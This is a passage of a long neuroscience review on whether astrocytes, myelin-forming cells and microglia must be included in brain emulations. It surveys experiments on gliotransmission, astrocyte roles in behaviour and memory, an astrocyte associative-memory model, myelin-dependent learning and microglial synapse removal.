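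Agulhon, Fiacco and McCarthy used genetically altered mice rather than the drug-based methods of earlier studies. One strain lacked IP3R2, the main channel through which IP3 releases calcium in astrocytes. In other mice, the astrocytes carried a foreign receptor that let the experimenters raise calcium on demand. LTP was normal in both kinds of mice. Agulhon told The Scientist, in *Brain cells' new role defunct?*, that the earlier methods could produce gliotransmission as an artefact.

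Henneberger's experiment tested whether astrocyte calcium can be treated as a constant, and it can't. But the rescue suggests that D-serine can be, at least for this kind of LTP, because LTP recovered with a steady supply in the bath, which carries no information about which synapse was active or when. A spiking model could therefore reproduce the result by assuming that enough D-serine is always present. Savtchouk and Volterra cite evidence that D-serine levels vary with the time of day, so that assumption might hold for an hour but fail over a day.

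Petravicz and colleagues extended the knockout approach to behaviour. They removed IP3R2 from more than 80% of astrocytes in mice. A mixture of three drugs that normally raises astrocyte calcium produced a response in 84 of 97 cells from ordinary mice, but in only 2 of 63 from the altered mice. Yet the altered mice matched their littermates in tests of anxiety, movement, startle and spatial learning. In a raised maze, for example, both groups made about 31% to 32% of their entries into the exposed arms. Petravicz and colleagues concluded that gliotransmission was unlikely to be a major influence on behaviour.

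The weak point is that they measured calcium in cell bodies, which account for no more than 3% of an astrocyte's calcium activity in awake mice, according to work that Savtchouk and Volterra cite. *A spatial threshold for astrocyte calcium surge* measured calcium in smaller domains in mice without IP3R2. Sensory stimulation raised activity there from 6% to 9%, while the change in cell bodies was not statistically significant. Astrocytes also have other types of IP3 receptor, according to *Astrocytic IP3Rs* (2021). Blocking every type in one astrocyte stopped LTP, although removing IP3R2 alone had not.

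The IP3R2 knockout badly weakens astrocyte calcium signals, even in the fine branches, but doesn't abolish them. *IP3R2-Mediated Astrocytic Ca2+ Transients Are Critical to Sustain Modulatory Effects of Locomotion on Neurons in Mouse Somatosensory Cortex* (2025) found fewer calcium events in every part of the cell that it could compare. Knockout mice still learn a maze normally, which is evidence against the lost signals playing a large role in that task.

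Results differ for other tasks and synapses. The 2025 study found that these calcium signals normally contribute to the changes that running causes in cortical neurons' activity. *Astrocytes Mediate In Vivo Cholinergic-Induced Synaptic Plasticity* (2012) found that the knockout altered a form of LTP that depends on acetylcholine. In *Astrocyte Store-Released Calcium Modulates Visual Cortex Synapse Development and Circuit Function* (2025), mice without IP3R2 responded poorly to a looming threat. Losing the channel also affected how visual synapses developed, so this last result may be less relevant to an emulation of an adult brain, which starts with its synapses already built.

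### The paired reviews of 2018

*The Journal of Neuroscience* published the two sides together. In *Multiple Lines of Evidence Indicate That Gliotransmission Does Not Occur under Physiological Conditions*, Fiacco and McCarthy (2018) accept that experimenters can make astrocytes release transmitters, but doubt that this happens in healthy brains. They argue that the supporting experiments stimulate astrocytes mechanically, change their voltage drastically, raise their calcium to very high levels or expose the whole tissue to drugs that many cell types can detect, and that more natural methods targeting only astrocytes tend to find no gliotransmission. They also reject the defence that gliotransmission needs delicate timing, because the methods that produce it are crude.

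Savtchouk and Volterra reply that strong stimulation differs from natural stimulation in kind, not just in strength. In their account, a series of brief calcium rises makes an astrocyte release transmitter repeatedly, while one long rise makes it release only once. The foreign receptor in the 2010 mice produced a rise lasting minutes, so its failure to affect LTP shows little about ordinary signals. They also stress that LTP takes many forms and that astrocytes may matter to only some of them.

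This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because supporters can always blame a negative result on the wrong circuit or the wrong pattern of calcium. The argument about molecular machinery was easier to settle. To release glutamate as neurons do, a cell must load it into small packets called vesicles, using a transporter such as VGLUT1. Surveys of gene activity had not detected this transporter in astrocytes, and *Lack of Evidence for Vesicular Glutamate Transporter Expression in Mouse Astrocytes* (2013) questioned whether the antibody stains that seemed to show it were specific. Savtchouk and Volterra replied that the surveys could miss small but sufficient amounts. They also suggested that deleting the transporter from astrocytes alone could settle the question.

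### A specialised minority of astrocytes

Volterra's group and its collaborators carried out that experiment in *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS* (de Ceglia, Ledonne and colleagues, 2023). They first combined eight sets of gene-activity data from the mouse hippocampus. The astrocytes fell into nine clusters, one of which expressed the genes for loading and releasing glutamate. Data from human hippocampus contained the same cluster.

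The researchers then blocked signalling between neurons in slices of hippocampus and watched for glutamate with a fluorescent sensor on the astrocytes. To trigger release, they gave the astrocytes an artificial receptor and a drug to activate it. Nine of 24 astrocytes reliably released glutamate in under a second, at small hotspots. Calcium rose in all the cells tested in a parallel experiment, so calcium alone isn't enough to cause release; the cell also needs the release machinery. After they deleted VGLUT1 from astrocytes, only 3 of 23 responded, and weakly.

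Fiacco and McCarthy's objection could apply to an artificial receptor, so de Ceglia and colleagues also activated a receptor that astrocytes naturally carry. Six of 18 cells released glutamate, but none of 20 did without that receptor. The gene activity of individual cells also matched their behaviour fairly well. In a sample of only 20 cells, four of them responders, classifying them by gene activity correctly identified 75% of the responders and 88% of the non-responders.

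The effects varied between circuits. LTP was weaker near astrocytes without VGLUT1, though the evidence was modest (*p* = 0.044), and the mice remembered a frightening place less well. In the substantia nigra, a midbrain area involved in movement, deleting the related transporter VGLUT2 from astrocytes increased the excitatory input to dopamine neurons. Glutamate from astrocytes there seems to activate receptors on the incoming axons that reduce the axons' output.

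Quanta Magazine's *These Cells Spark Electricity in the Brain. They're Not Neurons* (2023) points out that a specialised minority of glutamate-releasing astrocytes would explain much of the earlier conflict between results, because two laboratories could sample different astrocytes and both be right. These cells also make emulation harder because they have the same shape and electrical properties as ordinary astrocytes. A microscope image of shape alone probably wouldn't identify them, so the scan would also have to label particular molecules.

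The finding that only a subset of astrocytes releases glutamate still needs an independent test. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* (2025) accepts it but is a review with no new experiments, and no other laboratory appears to have published a direct replication or refutation in 2025 or 2026. Recent work has focused more on ATP and adenosine. Quanta Magazine reports that Thomas Papouin's group removed noradrenaline receptors from neurons in mice and found that noradrenaline still changed the synapses, because it acted entirely through astrocytes. *From metabolism to mood regulation* (2026) describes mice whose astrocytes lack the transporter that loads ATP for release. These astrocytes secreted about half as much ATP, and the mice behaved more anxiously. The evidence for ATP release therefore no longer depends on resolving the dispute about glutamate.

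### Testing uptake and potassium clearance

Even if astrocytes released nothing, they would still remove glutamate and potassium. Without this removal, glutamate builds up until it damages neurons, and excess potassium makes them overexcited. An emulation could replace both processes with constants only if variation in the removal rates within the healthy range didn't matter.

Glutamate uptake does slow when neurons are busy, because they release potassium, which makes the inside of the astrocyte less negative and slows its transporters. The research-news site preLights describes an experiment in which Armbruster and colleagues gave astrocytes extra potassium channels to limit this voltage change, and glutamate clearance then slowed less during activity. Slower clearance lets glutamate act for longer and spread further, so besides keeping synapses alive, uptake can affect which of them receive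 a signal. In *Organization of Astrocytic GLT-1 at Cortical Inhibitory Synapses*, Melone, Di Palma and colleagues (2026) study how astrocyte transporters are arranged where spilled-over glutamate can reach inhibitory synapses.

Potassium outside a neuron can influence it by changing its membrane voltage. If the concentration rises from 3 to 4 millimolar, the voltage at which potassium is in balance across the membrane shifts by about 8 millivolts. The neuron's resting voltage shifts less, because other ions leak too, but the fly model's firing threshold is only 7 millivolts above rest. *Recent molecular approaches to understanding astrocyte function in vivo* describes experiments in which calcium signals triggered by receptors made astrocytes absorb potassium faster, which altered excitatory currents in neurons. The effect vanished in mice without IP3R2. Potassium uptake is a housekeeping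 process, but it could account for some results that researchers had credited to gliotransmission.

No one has yet done the clamping test for either. Armbruster's extra channels nearly clamp the astrocyte's voltage, but the experiment measured glutamate, not learning or choice. A proper test would hold the clearance rates at healthy values while an animal performed a task, without letting either chemical build up.

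If clamping did matter, both processes would probably enter an emulation as filters, because the spikes of nearby neurons largely determine how much glutamate and potassium there is to remove. A modeller could let the 5-millisecond decay of *g* lengthen after heavy firing, and could raise each neuron's resting voltage according to recent spikes in physically nearby neurons, whether or not synapses connect them to it. The emulation would therefore need the positions of neurons and astrocytes as well as a list of their connections, and electron microscope images already contain those positions.

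## What astrocytes contribute to behaviour and memory

Mice that lack most of their astrocyte calcium signals can still learn a maze. Clearer evidence that astrocytes shape behaviour comes from a task in which fish give up, where disturbing the astrocytes clearly changes what the fish do.

### Zebrafish that stop swimming

A zebrafish larva in a current swims forwards to keep its place. Mu and colleagues (2019) put larvae in a virtual current, where they seemed to slip backwards however hard they swam. The fish first swam harder, then gave up after about 20 seconds, and tried again a little later. During the failed attempts, neurons that release noradrenaline fired and calcium built up in the astroglia, fish cells similar to mammalian astrocytes. Quanta Magazine reports that the fish never stopped swimming when the researchers disabled these cells with a laser, and stopped right away when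 the researchers activated them.

In 2025, *Science* published three papers on how noradrenaline acts through astrocytes. One of them, *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, by Chen, Duque and colleagues, traces the steps between the calcium rise and the decision to stop swimming. They held larvae in gel with their tails free and projected moving stripes onto the chamber floor. In control periods, each swim made the stripes drift backwards, as if the fish were moving forward. In futile periods, swimming had no effect on the stripes.

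Chen and colleagues found that noradrenaline makes the astroglia release ATP, which turns into adenosine outside the cells. The adenosine excites neurons in the hindbrain that suppress swimming. Interfering with most of these steps changed how much time the fish spent passive:

| Manipulation | Fish (treated / control) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block α1 noradrenaline receptors | 14 / 16 | Less passivity (*P* = 0.0006), same initial burst of effort |
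| Block β noradrenaline receptors | 15 / 16 | Weaker burst of effort (*P* = 0.001), no significant change in passivity |
| Release extra ATP with a flash of ultraviolet light | 10 / 9 | More passivity (*P* = 0.0138) |
| Block an enzyme that makes adenosine | 16 / 16 | Less passivity (*P* = 0.0008) |
| Block adenosine receptors with caffeine | 16 / 15 | Less passivity (*P* = 0.0215), same rate of struggling |

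These drugs reached the whole fish, so they could have acted on neurons as well. To weaken the astroglial step while leaving neurons intact, Chen and colleagues also bred fish whose astroglia alone carried an extra pump that removes calcium. In these fish, futile swimming raised astroglial calcium less and triggered less ATP release (five fish against four controls, *P* = 0.0038), and the fish stayed passive for less time. They otherwise behaved like their siblings.

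*A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* reports that the same noradrenaline neurons also drive the fish's response to low oxygen, so the signal isn't specific to futility. Destroying these neurons substantially reduced the resulting change in swimming.

### A one-variable model of giving up

One slow variable is enough to reproduce the basic pattern. Let *a* be the calcium level in the hindbrain's astroglia, scaled so that endless futile swimming would bring it to 1:

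$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{n(t) - a}{30}$$

Time is in seconds, and *n* is 1 while the fish swims in vain and 0 otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that the fish gives up when *a* reaches 0.49 and tries again when *a* falls to 0.18. The fish then swims for 20 seconds, rests for 30, and gives up after only 14 seconds the next time, because some calcium is left over from the first attempt.

In the model, holding *a* below 0.18 makes the fish swim indefinitely, as the laser treatment did. Holding it above 0.49 stops the fish immediately, as artificial activation did. Between those values, the fish stays in whichever state it was already in, swimming or resting. No constant value of *a* produces the cycle of swimming and resting, so *a* passes the clamping test in the model.

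The evidence from real fish is nearly as good. The laser is a poor way to clamp astroglial calcium because it disables all the cells' functions. The calcium pump is better, since small local calcium events continued and the fish stayed healthy, but it only partly prevented the rise in calcium. Nobody has held astroglial calcium at a series of healthy levels. Still, very low and very high calcium produce opposite failures, which is hard to explain if the cells only keep the neurons alive.

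As with the simple astrocyte filter described earlier, an emulation could compute *a* from recent spikes, here those of the noradrenaline neurons, without measuring it in the tissue. Chen and colleagues describe the astroglial response to noradrenaline as widespread and quite synchronised, so one value might serve the whole hindbrain. They add that the effects of the response could still differ between regions, for example if some have more adenosine receptors.

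### Noradrenaline at mouse synapses

The mouse paper, *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024, first released as a preprint), tested the same chemical pathway in slices of hippocampus. The researchers stimulated incoming axons and measured the response of the receiving neurons. Adding noradrenaline weakened the response by about 23% in control slices.

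They then deleted one noradrenaline receptor, called α1A, from either neurons or astrocytes. The virus used to delete it reached almost 90% of the neurons in one group of mice and 76% of the astrocytes in another. Noradrenaline still weakened synapses when neurons lacked the receptor, but had no effect when astrocytes lacked it. DNA tests on the sorted cells showed that both deletions were incomplete, with 46% less of the intact gene in the treated neurons and 37% less in the treated astrocytes. But the smaller measured reduction, in astrocytes, abolished the effect, so incomplete deletion is unlikely to explain why noradrenaline still worked after the deletion in neurons.

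Another experiment, by Lefton and colleagues, came closer to clamping astrocytes at their normal baseline. It used a protein that cut the cells' calcium response to noradrenaline by 75% but left their spontaneous calcium activity virtually unchanged. Noradrenaline then weakened synapses by only 4.8%, which was not statistically significant. Two other ways of suppressing astrocyte calcium gave the same result. The synapses could still respond, since adenosine applied directly weakened them.

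The remaining 4.8% could be due to some calcium signal getting through or to noradrenaline acting weakly on neurons directly. Deleting the receptor removed the effect entirely, which favours the first explanation.

This is the cleanest clamping result for astrocytes, but it measures the strength of synapses in a slice, not animal behaviour. The researchers also delivered the dose through the fluid bathing the slice. When they instead used light to make noradrenaline fibres fire once a second, the synapses weakened only modestly. The weakening began within 20 seconds and ended within two minutes of the light going off.

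This finding may matter less for an emulation than for biology. If astrocytes only relay the noradrenaline signal that weakens synapses, a modeller can omit them and scale the synaptic weights by recent noradrenaline levels. (Noradrenaline also acts directly on neurons in other ways, which belong under neuromodulators.)

### When astrocytes respond to other transmitters

The fruit-fly work suggests that astrocytes do more than pass the signal on. *Adrenergic signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* (Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the third *Science* paper, describes the fly experiment mentioned earlier. The researchers blocked neuronal firing in the larva's nerve cord and applied tyramine, one of the fly's counterparts of noradrenaline. About three minutes later, the astrocytes had become able to respond to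 dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine and GABA.

Tyramine makes astrocytes responsive to dopamine by keeping more dopamine receptors on the cell surface. Astrocytes normally keep pulling these receptors inside, and tyramine slows this process. Dopamine had no effect 30 seconds after tyramine but could begin to have one after 60. Raising astrocyte calcium by another route did not make the cells responsive, so a model that tracked only calcium would miss this change in responsiveness.

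Guttenplan and colleagues rolled larvae onto their backs and timed how long they took to turn over. Larvae with less of the dopamine receptor in their astrocytes took longer (*P* = 0.003 and 0.0034 with two versions of the genetic tool), although they crawled normally. The delay remained when the researchers added a gene that protected the receptor in neurons. Making astrocytes pull in more receptors from their surface also slowed the larvae, and making them pull in fewer sped them up (*P* = 0.0488). These opposite effects are good evidence of specificity, since more of something that only keeps cells alive would not normally speed an animal up. The researchers did not hold the number of surface receptors constant, so the experiment isn't a clamping test.

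The gate can also reverse dopamine's effect. Dopamine normally reduced the activity of the larva's dopamine neurons, but increased it when a drug kept receptors on the surface. Removing the receptor from astrocytes made dopamine reduce the neurons' activity again. Guttenplan told The Transmitter, in *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior*, that astrocyte calcium is less clearly related to its effects than neuronal calcium is.

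An emulation could model this with two variables per region, one for recent noradrenaline and one for how responsive the astrocytes are. It would need more variables if the gate opened separately around different synapses, which Guttenplan and colleagues propose but didn't test. Noradrenaline also made cultured rat astrocytes respond to a dose of dopamine too weak to trigger a response on its own, though cells in culture are limited evidence about a living brain.

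### Astrocyte ensembles and recall

Giving up and turning over involve states that last for seconds or minutes, but memories can last for years, too long for a fading calcium signal to store. The evidence that astrocytes take part in memory comes mostly from fear conditioning, in which a mouse receives foot shocks in a chamber and later freezes when it returns there. Neurons active during the shocks switch on a gene called *Fos*. Researchers can tag these cells, known as engram neurons, and reactivate them later.

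Williamson, Kwon and colleagues applied the same idea to astrocytes. *Recent optical approaches for anatomical and functional dissection of neuron–astrocyte circuitry* describes how they used a virus and a drug to give a permanent glow to hippocampal astrocytes that switched on *Fos* around the time of conditioning. The tagged astrocytes had larger and longer calcium signals and interacted preferentially with engram neurons. According to *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity*, only 2% to 4% of hippocampal astrocytes switched on the gene. Artificially activating these astrocytes reactivated the engram neurons, and the mice showed signs of recall in places where nothing had happened to them. Deleting *Fos* from astrocytes disrupted learning and recall.

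Activating astrocytes without selecting them can have a different effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) found that it weakened fear memory in rats (*Activation of astrocytes in hippocampus decreases fear memory through adenosine A1 receptors*). The species and methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but one would expect this contrast if it matters which astrocytes are active.

### A trace that lasts for days

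Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025), in *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, tagged astrocytes across 677 regions, about 81% of the mouse brain. They compared four groups of four to six mice: those tagged after shocks, those tagged after recall a day later, those shocked but left in their home cages, and those never shocked. The shocks alone barely changed the number of tagged astrocytes. Recall increased it in many regions, especially the amygdala, which is important for fear. The shocked mice left in their home cages did not show this increase, so it was not just a delayed effect of the shocks.

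This seems to conflict with the hippocampal tagging, where conditioning was enough to tag astrocytes. Dewa and colleagues suspect that novelty explains such results. Their own mice had spent three days getting used to the procedure. When the team skipped that step and used a new chamber, conditioning did tag astrocytes in many regions, including part of the hippocampus. Some astrocytes that look like part of a fear memory may therefore be responding to an unfamiliar place.

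In the proposed mechanism, the shocks cause amygdala astrocytes to make more noradrenaline receptors, which peak about a day later. If the mouse then recalls the experience, noradrenaline and signals from nearby engram neurons arrive together, and the astrocytes would then switch on *Fos* and a signalling molecule called IGFBP2. Blocking β receptors reduced the number of tagged astrocytes, as did silencing the noradrenaline neurons, the amygdala or only the engram neurons, with four or five mice per group. Interfering with the astrocytes' signalling altered the stability and precision of the memory.

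### Storing content or permitting storage

The astrocyte trace that Dewa and colleagues found seems mainly to permit storage, meaning that changing it affects whether a memory lasts rather than which memory comes back. Engram neurons are already active at conditioning, before the astrocytes respond, and the astrocytes contribute most when recall has made the memory temporarily unstable. In the commentary *Beyond neurons*, Bakr and Salama (2026) also describe the trace as helping to stabilise recalled memories. The effect on precision is a reason for caution, because a less precise memory has different content.

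The astrocyte ensemble in the hippocampus is harder to classify, because activating it brings back a memory. But the tagged astrocytes sit beside the engram neurons, and making those neurons more excitable might be enough to trigger recall of a memory stored in their synapses. A better test, which nobody has reported, would tag the astrocytes for two memories in one mouse and exchange their molecular states without altering any synapse. If the memories swapped too, the astrocytes would hold content.

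These studies also do not clamp the astrocytes' state. Deleting *Fos* shows necessity, as does removing a stress-hormone receptor from astrocytes. *Glucocorticoid receptor signaling in astrocytes is required for aversive memory formation* reports that mice without this receptor in their astrocytes froze normally during training but less than control mice in all four later tests. Metabolic support could explain some such results. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* notes that noradrenaline acting on β receptors also makes astrocytes release lactate, which supports neurons while they form memories.

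Leaving out even a permissive trace could harm an emulation. Suppose someone scanned a brain the day after a frightening event and the emulation started without the extra receptors. Their absence would matter for only a few days, but if the emulated person recalled the event during that time, the memory might not stabilise and could be lost permanently. The scan would therefore need to record receptor levels or gene activity in astrocytes. Unlike a calcium gradient, the molecules involved might survive in a fixed tissue sample.

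### Mice with human glia

In *Forebrain Engraftment by Human Glial Progenitor Cells Enhances Synaptic Plasticity and Learning in Adult Mice*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2013) transplanted human cells that develop into glia into the brains of newborn mice. The mice had weakened immune systems, so they would not reject the cells. The cells spread and produced large human astrocytes, whose calcium signals travelled three times as fast as those of the mouse astrocytes. As adults, the mice had stronger LTP and did better in a maze, in remembering where objects had been, and in two kinds of fear conditioning. Mice that received mouse progenitors did not improve, so the transplant alone did not cause these gains.

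The result is striking but hard to interpret. The human cells were present throughout development and may have changed how the mice's neurons wired up. Many of them remained progenitors, so astrocytes may not account for the whole effect. Human cells may also release different amounts of many substances than mouse cells do, and a constant difference in one of them could make synapses easier to strengthen. In that case a spiking network could match the effect with a different learning rate. The experiment compares human and mouse glia and doesn't show that moment-to-moment changes in either kind carry information.

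### A mathematical model of astrocyte memory

*Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2023) is a theoretical study of what astrocytes could store. An associative memory is a network that recovers a whole stored pattern from part of it. In the classic version, the Hopfield network, each pattern creates a valley in an "energy" landscape, and the network's activity moves downhill to the bottom of one. Storing too many patterns makes the valleys merge.

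Their model has *N* neurons, a synapse between every pair, and an astrocyte branch at each synapse. Calcium or another molecule passes between branches, and the number *T*ᵢⱼₖₗ says how strongly the branch at synapse *kl* affects the branch at synapse *ij*. The full energy has six terms: one each for the neurons, synapses and branches, and three for the interactions between neurons and synapses, between synapses and branches, and among branches. Once the synapses and branches have settled, the energy depends only on the neurons:

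$$E = \left[\sum_i x_i\phi_i - \mathcal{L}\right] - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i,j,k,l} T_{ijkl}\,\phi_i\phi_j\phi_k\phi_l$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a neuron's voltage, φᵢ is its firing rate, and the function 𝓛 determines how firing rate depends on voltage. The last term links neurons in groups of four because each synapse links two neurons, and the astrocyte lets activity at one synapse affect another that may be far away.

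To store *K* patterns, where ξᵢ is the value of neuron *i* in a pattern, Kozachkov and colleagues set *T* to the sum of ξᵢξⱼξₖξₗ over all the patterns. The last term then becomes

$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\left(\sum_i \xi_i^{\mu}\phi_i\right)^4$$

The inner sum measures how closely the current activity matches pattern μ. Krotov and Hopfield had already studied energy functions that raise this match to higher powers in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016). The classic network is the case where the power is 2.

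The fourth power helps because it exaggerates good matches. In a network of 100 neurons whose values are +1 or −1, a perfect match scores 100, while an unrelated random pattern typically scores about +10 or −10. Squaring gives 10,000 against 100, a ratio of 100 to 1. The fourth power gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1, so the network can store many more unrelated patterns before they interfere with recall of the right one. Capacity grows roughly as *N*³, compared with *N* for the classic network.

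Kozachkov and colleagues emphasise the number of memories per "compute unit", counting each neuron, synapse and branch as a unit. A network of *N* neurons has about *N*² units, and the number of memories per unit grows in proportion to *N*, whereas in an earlier biological proposal it stayed constant. But this measure doesn't count the connections between branches. A network of 100 neurons has 10,000 branches, and it reaches full capacity only if every branch influences all the others, which requires 100 million separately set values of *T*. Kozachkov and colleagues calculate that if each branch connects to *r* others, the network can store about *rN* patterns, or 10,000 when *r* = 100. If the branches don't communicate, the advantage disappears, because the extra capacity comes from the additional adjustable values.

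Real astrocytes may not be able to supply those numbers. With patterns of +1 and −1, some values of *T* are negative, meaning that more calcium in one branch lowers calcium in another. Simple diffusion can't do that, although a more complicated transport process might. Astrocytes may also be too slow, since people often recall things faster than many astrocyte signals change. The calculation doesn't settle this, because it finds the state the network reaches but not how long it takes to get there.

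In simulations, the network retrieved images from a stored set of 25. Another version, trained without the symmetries that the proof requires, filled in images with about 40% of their pixels hidden. These results show that the equations work, but they are not evidence that real astrocytes follow them. Kozachkov and colleagues predict that hindering calcium diffusion inside astrocytes would significantly impair recall. An experiment to test this would have to keep the average calcium level unchanged, because otherwise it would only repeat the necessity test.

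*Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) cites a newer memory model that may rival the claimed capacity. The model's title describes it as "biologically plausible" and its capacity as exponential.

### One slow variable per region, astrocyte or synapse

The futility experiments and the weakening of mouse synapses by noradrenaline come closest to passing the clamping test. One or two slow variables per region could probably reproduce both, and may also reproduce the fly's righting response. All of these variables follow from the spikes of neurons that release neuromodulators.

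A regional average could not reproduce the memory ensembles. If 3% of the astrocytes in a region are in a special state, the average does not identify which ones, and the evidence suggests that their position beside particular engram neurons matters. The emulation would need at least one slow variable for each astrocyte, and a measurement of that variable, because its value would depend on events over the previous days.

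No experiment here requires a separate astrocyte variable at every synapse. The associative-memory model does, and it also requires the strengths of the connections between astrocyte branches, which no current brain map records. A simpler model with one variable per astrocyte would need little extra computation if it already tracked every synapse, because each astrocyte touches so many synapses. Finding the right starting values would be much harder than running the extra computation.

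## Myelin-forming cells and microglia

Electron microscope images of a dead brain show which axons have myelin and which synapses exist, so an emulation can start with both in place even if it contains no glia. But in a living adult brain, oligodendrocytes, the cells that make myelin, keep adding it, and microglia may keep removing synapses. Most of these changes take days or weeks, so omitting them matters little in a short run of an emulation but could matter a great deal in a long one.

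### How myelin sets conduction delay

An oligodendrocyte wraps its membrane around nearby axons in a tight spiral, forming stretches of myelin called sheaths, separated by short bare gaps called nodes of Ranvier. A sheath reduces both the current that leaks out of the axon and the charge needed to change its voltage. The ion channels that renew the spike are concentrated at the nodes, so the spike in effect jumps from node to node and travels much faster than it would along a bare axon. Steadman, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Disruption of Oligodendrogenesis Impairs Memory Consolidation in Adult Mice*, note that the speed depends on the axon's diameter and on the thickness and spacing of its myelin.

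Conduction delay is length divided by speed. A spike takes 20 milliseconds to travel along a 10-centimetre axon at 5 metres per second, and 10 milliseconds at 10 metres per second.

Whether those 10 milliseconds matter depends on the receiving neuron. Suppose the neuron from the fly model gets two inputs, each through 85 excitatory synapses. Either input alone raises its voltage by at most 3.7 millivolts. If both arrive together, the voltage climbs 7.4 millivolts above rest, past the 7-millivolt threshold, and the neuron fires. If one arrives 10 milliseconds late, the effect of the first has begun to fade, so the voltage peaks at 6.6 millivolts and the neuron doesn't fire. The delay makes this difference only within a narrow range of input strengths. With 90 synapses per input the neuron fires either way, and with 80 it never fires. A neuron whose voltage fades faster would be more sensitive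 to the delay. Timing can also matter when it doesn't change the immediate response, because in many models that learn, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on which neuron fired first.

The fly model gives every connection the same delay, 1.8 milliseconds. In a larger brain, a modeller could instead estimate a separate delay for each connection from the axon's length, diameter and myelin. The model would not need to include oligodendrocytes as long as the myelin stays as it was in the scan.

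### Learning without new myelin

Adult brains contain precursor cells that keep dividing and turning into oligodendrocytes. They need the gene *Myrf* to mature. Deleting *Myrf* from these precursors in an adult mouse stops nearly all new myelin from forming but leaves the existing myelin intact. This comes close to the clamping test, because the mouse keeps a healthy amount of myelin that can no longer adapt.

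McKenzie and colleagues (2014) used the method to study motor learning, cutting the production of oligodendrocytes to about 10% of normal. Three weeks later, they gave the mice a running wheel with unevenly spaced rungs, which an ordinary mouse takes about a week to master. Both the 32 altered mice and the 36 controls improved, but the altered mice were slower on average (*P* = 0.0003). The groups overlapped a good deal, although a third of the controls ran further that week than the best of the altered mice. In a separate experiment, mice learned the wheel before the deletion. When they used it again three weeks after the deletion, they ran as well as controls, so they didn't need new oligodendrocytes to use a skill they already had.

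Pan, Mayoral and colleagues (2020), in *Preservation of a remote fear memory requires new myelin formation*, tested mice's memory of a chamber where they had received foot shocks. A day later, mice with the deletion froze about as much as controls. After 30 days, they spent 24 percentage points less of the test frozen than controls did (11 mice per group, 95% confidence interval 9 to 40 points). In a second cohort, the deletion was made only five days before the shocks, and the gap at 30 days was 18 points. The overall analysis of that cohort was not significant (*P* = 0.23), so the second result is weaker support.

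Pan and colleagues also did the opposite, promoting myelin formation with the drug clemastine. The drug kept freezing high over the month, but not in mice that couldn't make new myelin. The treated mice also froze more in a chamber that merely resembled the original. Extra myelin may therefore preserve a memory but make it less precise.

Steadman and colleagues trained mice to find a platform in a pool and deleted *Myrf* as soon as training ended. A day later, the 21 altered mice searched the right area as much as the 28 controls. At 28 days they searched it less than the controls did (*p* = 0.0072), though still more than other parts of the pool. Deleting *Myrf* 25 days after training did not impair memory at 28 days, so the memory seems to need new oligodendrocytes only earlier. Rawlings-Mortimer and Johansen-Berg (2023), in *Rescue of Long-Term Spatial Memory by 7,8-Dihydroxyflavone*,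 found a similar deficit at 28 days. Giving the mice the drug after each training session prevented the deficit and increased the number of new oligodendrocytes.

Newer work extends the result to other tasks. *Oligodendrocyte dynamics dictate cognitive performance outcomes of working memory training in mice* reports that deleting *Myrf* strongly reduced how much mice improved with practice on mazes that tax working memory. In *Forelimb Motor Learning and Memory Consolidation Drives Distinct Oligodendrocyte Plasticity*, mice learned a reaching task for ten days before the deletion. By day 34 after training, the success rate was 32.5% in 17 controls and 22.1% in 15 mice with the deletion (*p* = 0.022). About half of that gap existed before the deletion, when the rates were 45.8% and 40.9%, although that earlier difference could easily be due to chance. It is fairer to compare each group with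 its own original success rate, of which the controls kept 71% and the mice with the deletion 54%.

### Whether delay is the reason

McKenzie, Pan and Steadman all showed that new oligodendrocytes matter, but none measured spike arrival times. The case for conduction delay is therefore indirect, and some effects may appear too early for new myelin to explain. On the uneven wheel, altered mice can fall behind within hours, while Pan and colleagues found almost no new myelinating cells in the prefrontal cortex after a week. They suggest that young oligodendrocytes may help in other ways, such as supplying axons with energy or regulating neurotransmitters. *From synapse to sheath* adds that deleting *Myrf* abolishes every aspect of oligodendrocyte production, so the experiment cannot separate these roles.

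Steadman and colleagues looked for a change in timing between brain regions. During sleep, bursts of fast waves in the hippocampus (ripples) tend to coincide with slower bursts in the cortex (spindles), and this coupling seems to help stabilise memories. Fear training strengthened the coupling in control mice but not in mice with the deletion. However, the researchers recorded it straight after training, probably too early for finished myelin to have caused the difference. Neither training nor the deletion changed the average lag between a ripple and a spindle, which was about 110 milliseconds.

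The slow memory loss fits the myelin explanation better. Altered mice remember normally after a day but worse after a month, which is roughly how long new myelin takes to build up. *Microglia regulate central nervous system myelin growth and integrity* complicates this explanation. It reports that mice born without microglia learned largely normally, yet showed no increase in myelinated axons after spatial training. The number of myelinated axons in a mouse also did not predict how well it relearned a task when the rules changed. The count may be the wrong measure if what matters is which axons have myelin, and where along their length.

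### How microglia remove synapses

Microglia engulf debris and dead cells, and can also engulf synapses. *On Complement, Memory, and Microglia* (Klein, 2020) describes how they select a synapse. A protein called C1q attaches to a weak synapse and attracts another protein, C3. Both belong to the complement system, a set of immune proteins that mark things for removal. Microglia have a receptor for C3, which lets them bind to the marked synapse and engulf it. According to *Immunological synapse*, other molecules, such as CD47, protect against engulfment, and microglia sometimes remove only part of the synapse's sending side.

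Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether this process makes adult mice forget. In Klein's account, ordinary mice froze less in a chamber 35 days after receiving shocks there than after 5 days. Mice whose microglia had been removed froze about as much at 35 days as ordinary mice did at 5. The Conversation's *Brain cells long thought of as passive play key role in memory* instead reports a fall from 70% to 20% in ordinary mice, and a final figure of about 50% in mice without microglia. The article is unclear about what the percentages measure, but they suggest that removing microglia slowed forgetting without stopping it.

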